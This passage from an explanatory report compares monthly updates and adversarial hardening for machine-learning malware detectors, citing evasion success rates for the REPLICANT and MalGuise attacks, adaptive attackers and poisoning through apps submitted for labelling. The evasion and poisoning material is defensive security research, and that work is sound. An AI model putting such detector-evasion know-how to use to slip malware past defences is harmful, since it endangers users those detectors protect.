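| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with evasive samples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updates and hardening solve different problems. Updates alone nearly doubled F1 over time but left the detectors with almost no defence against REPLICANT. Hardening alone stopped these attacks but improved F1 over time by less than three points, except for the random forest, whose F1 rose from 23.5 to a still poor 31.8.

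Ordinary monthly updates also undid part of the hardening, raising the success rate of white-box attacks on the hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. The new apps used in the updates reflected changes in ordinary malware but included no versions altered by REPLICANT, so the detectors could adapt to them and lose some of what they had learned from evasive samples.

A model that is more robust overall can still fail against attacks that its predecessor resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) tested updates in which a more robust image classifier replaced a less robust one. Roughly 2% to 6% of the adversarial images that the old model had classified correctly fooled the new one. A security team that checked only average robustness after an update would miss these failures.

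McFadden and colleagues avoided most of the loss by running one round of REPLICANT on the malware collected for each update and adding the evasive versions to the new training data. The success rate of white-box attacks stayed at 0.6%, and F1 over time was 49.0, not statistically different from the 49.8 with ordinary updates alone. Analysts don't have to label the evasive versions, because a disguised malicious app is still malicious, but the developer has to run another search every month.

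#### Attackers who also adapt

In the three-year test, the attackers kept the policies they had learned at the start, while the detectors continued to learn. Real attackers could train a new policy after every detector update, so their success rates would probably be higher than those in the table.

The hardened detectors without updates give an idea of how large the error could be. The fixed white-box policy evaded them 0.1% of the time, but new policies trained against them had succeeded 9.9% of the time in the earlier test. The two tests cover different periods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold difference. The true risk of evasion could therefore be well above 0.6% after updates with evasive samples, and far above 19.4% after ordinary updates.

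Li and colleagues' monthly updates provide a more realistic test over a shorter period. After each update, they ran fresh attacks using malware from the following month. Hardening on recent files cut MalGuise's success in these attacks from 12.9% to 5.1%. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before, so some protection carried over to new malware.

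That result is also limited because Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine versions of their detector had caught, which left between 54 and 541 files per test and favoured malware that was easy to recognise. The study can't show whether protection builds up or weakens over many updates, because each update started from the same older data plus one recent month. MalGuise used the same kind of manipulation throughout.

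Regular updates also give attackers a way to influence training. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) warns that an attacker could submit apps designed to be selected for labelling. Even if analysts label every one correctly, the apps could shift the detector's decision boundary enough to let other malware through. Updates with evasive samples carry the same risk because they rely on the same incoming apps. McFadden and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to exploit this.
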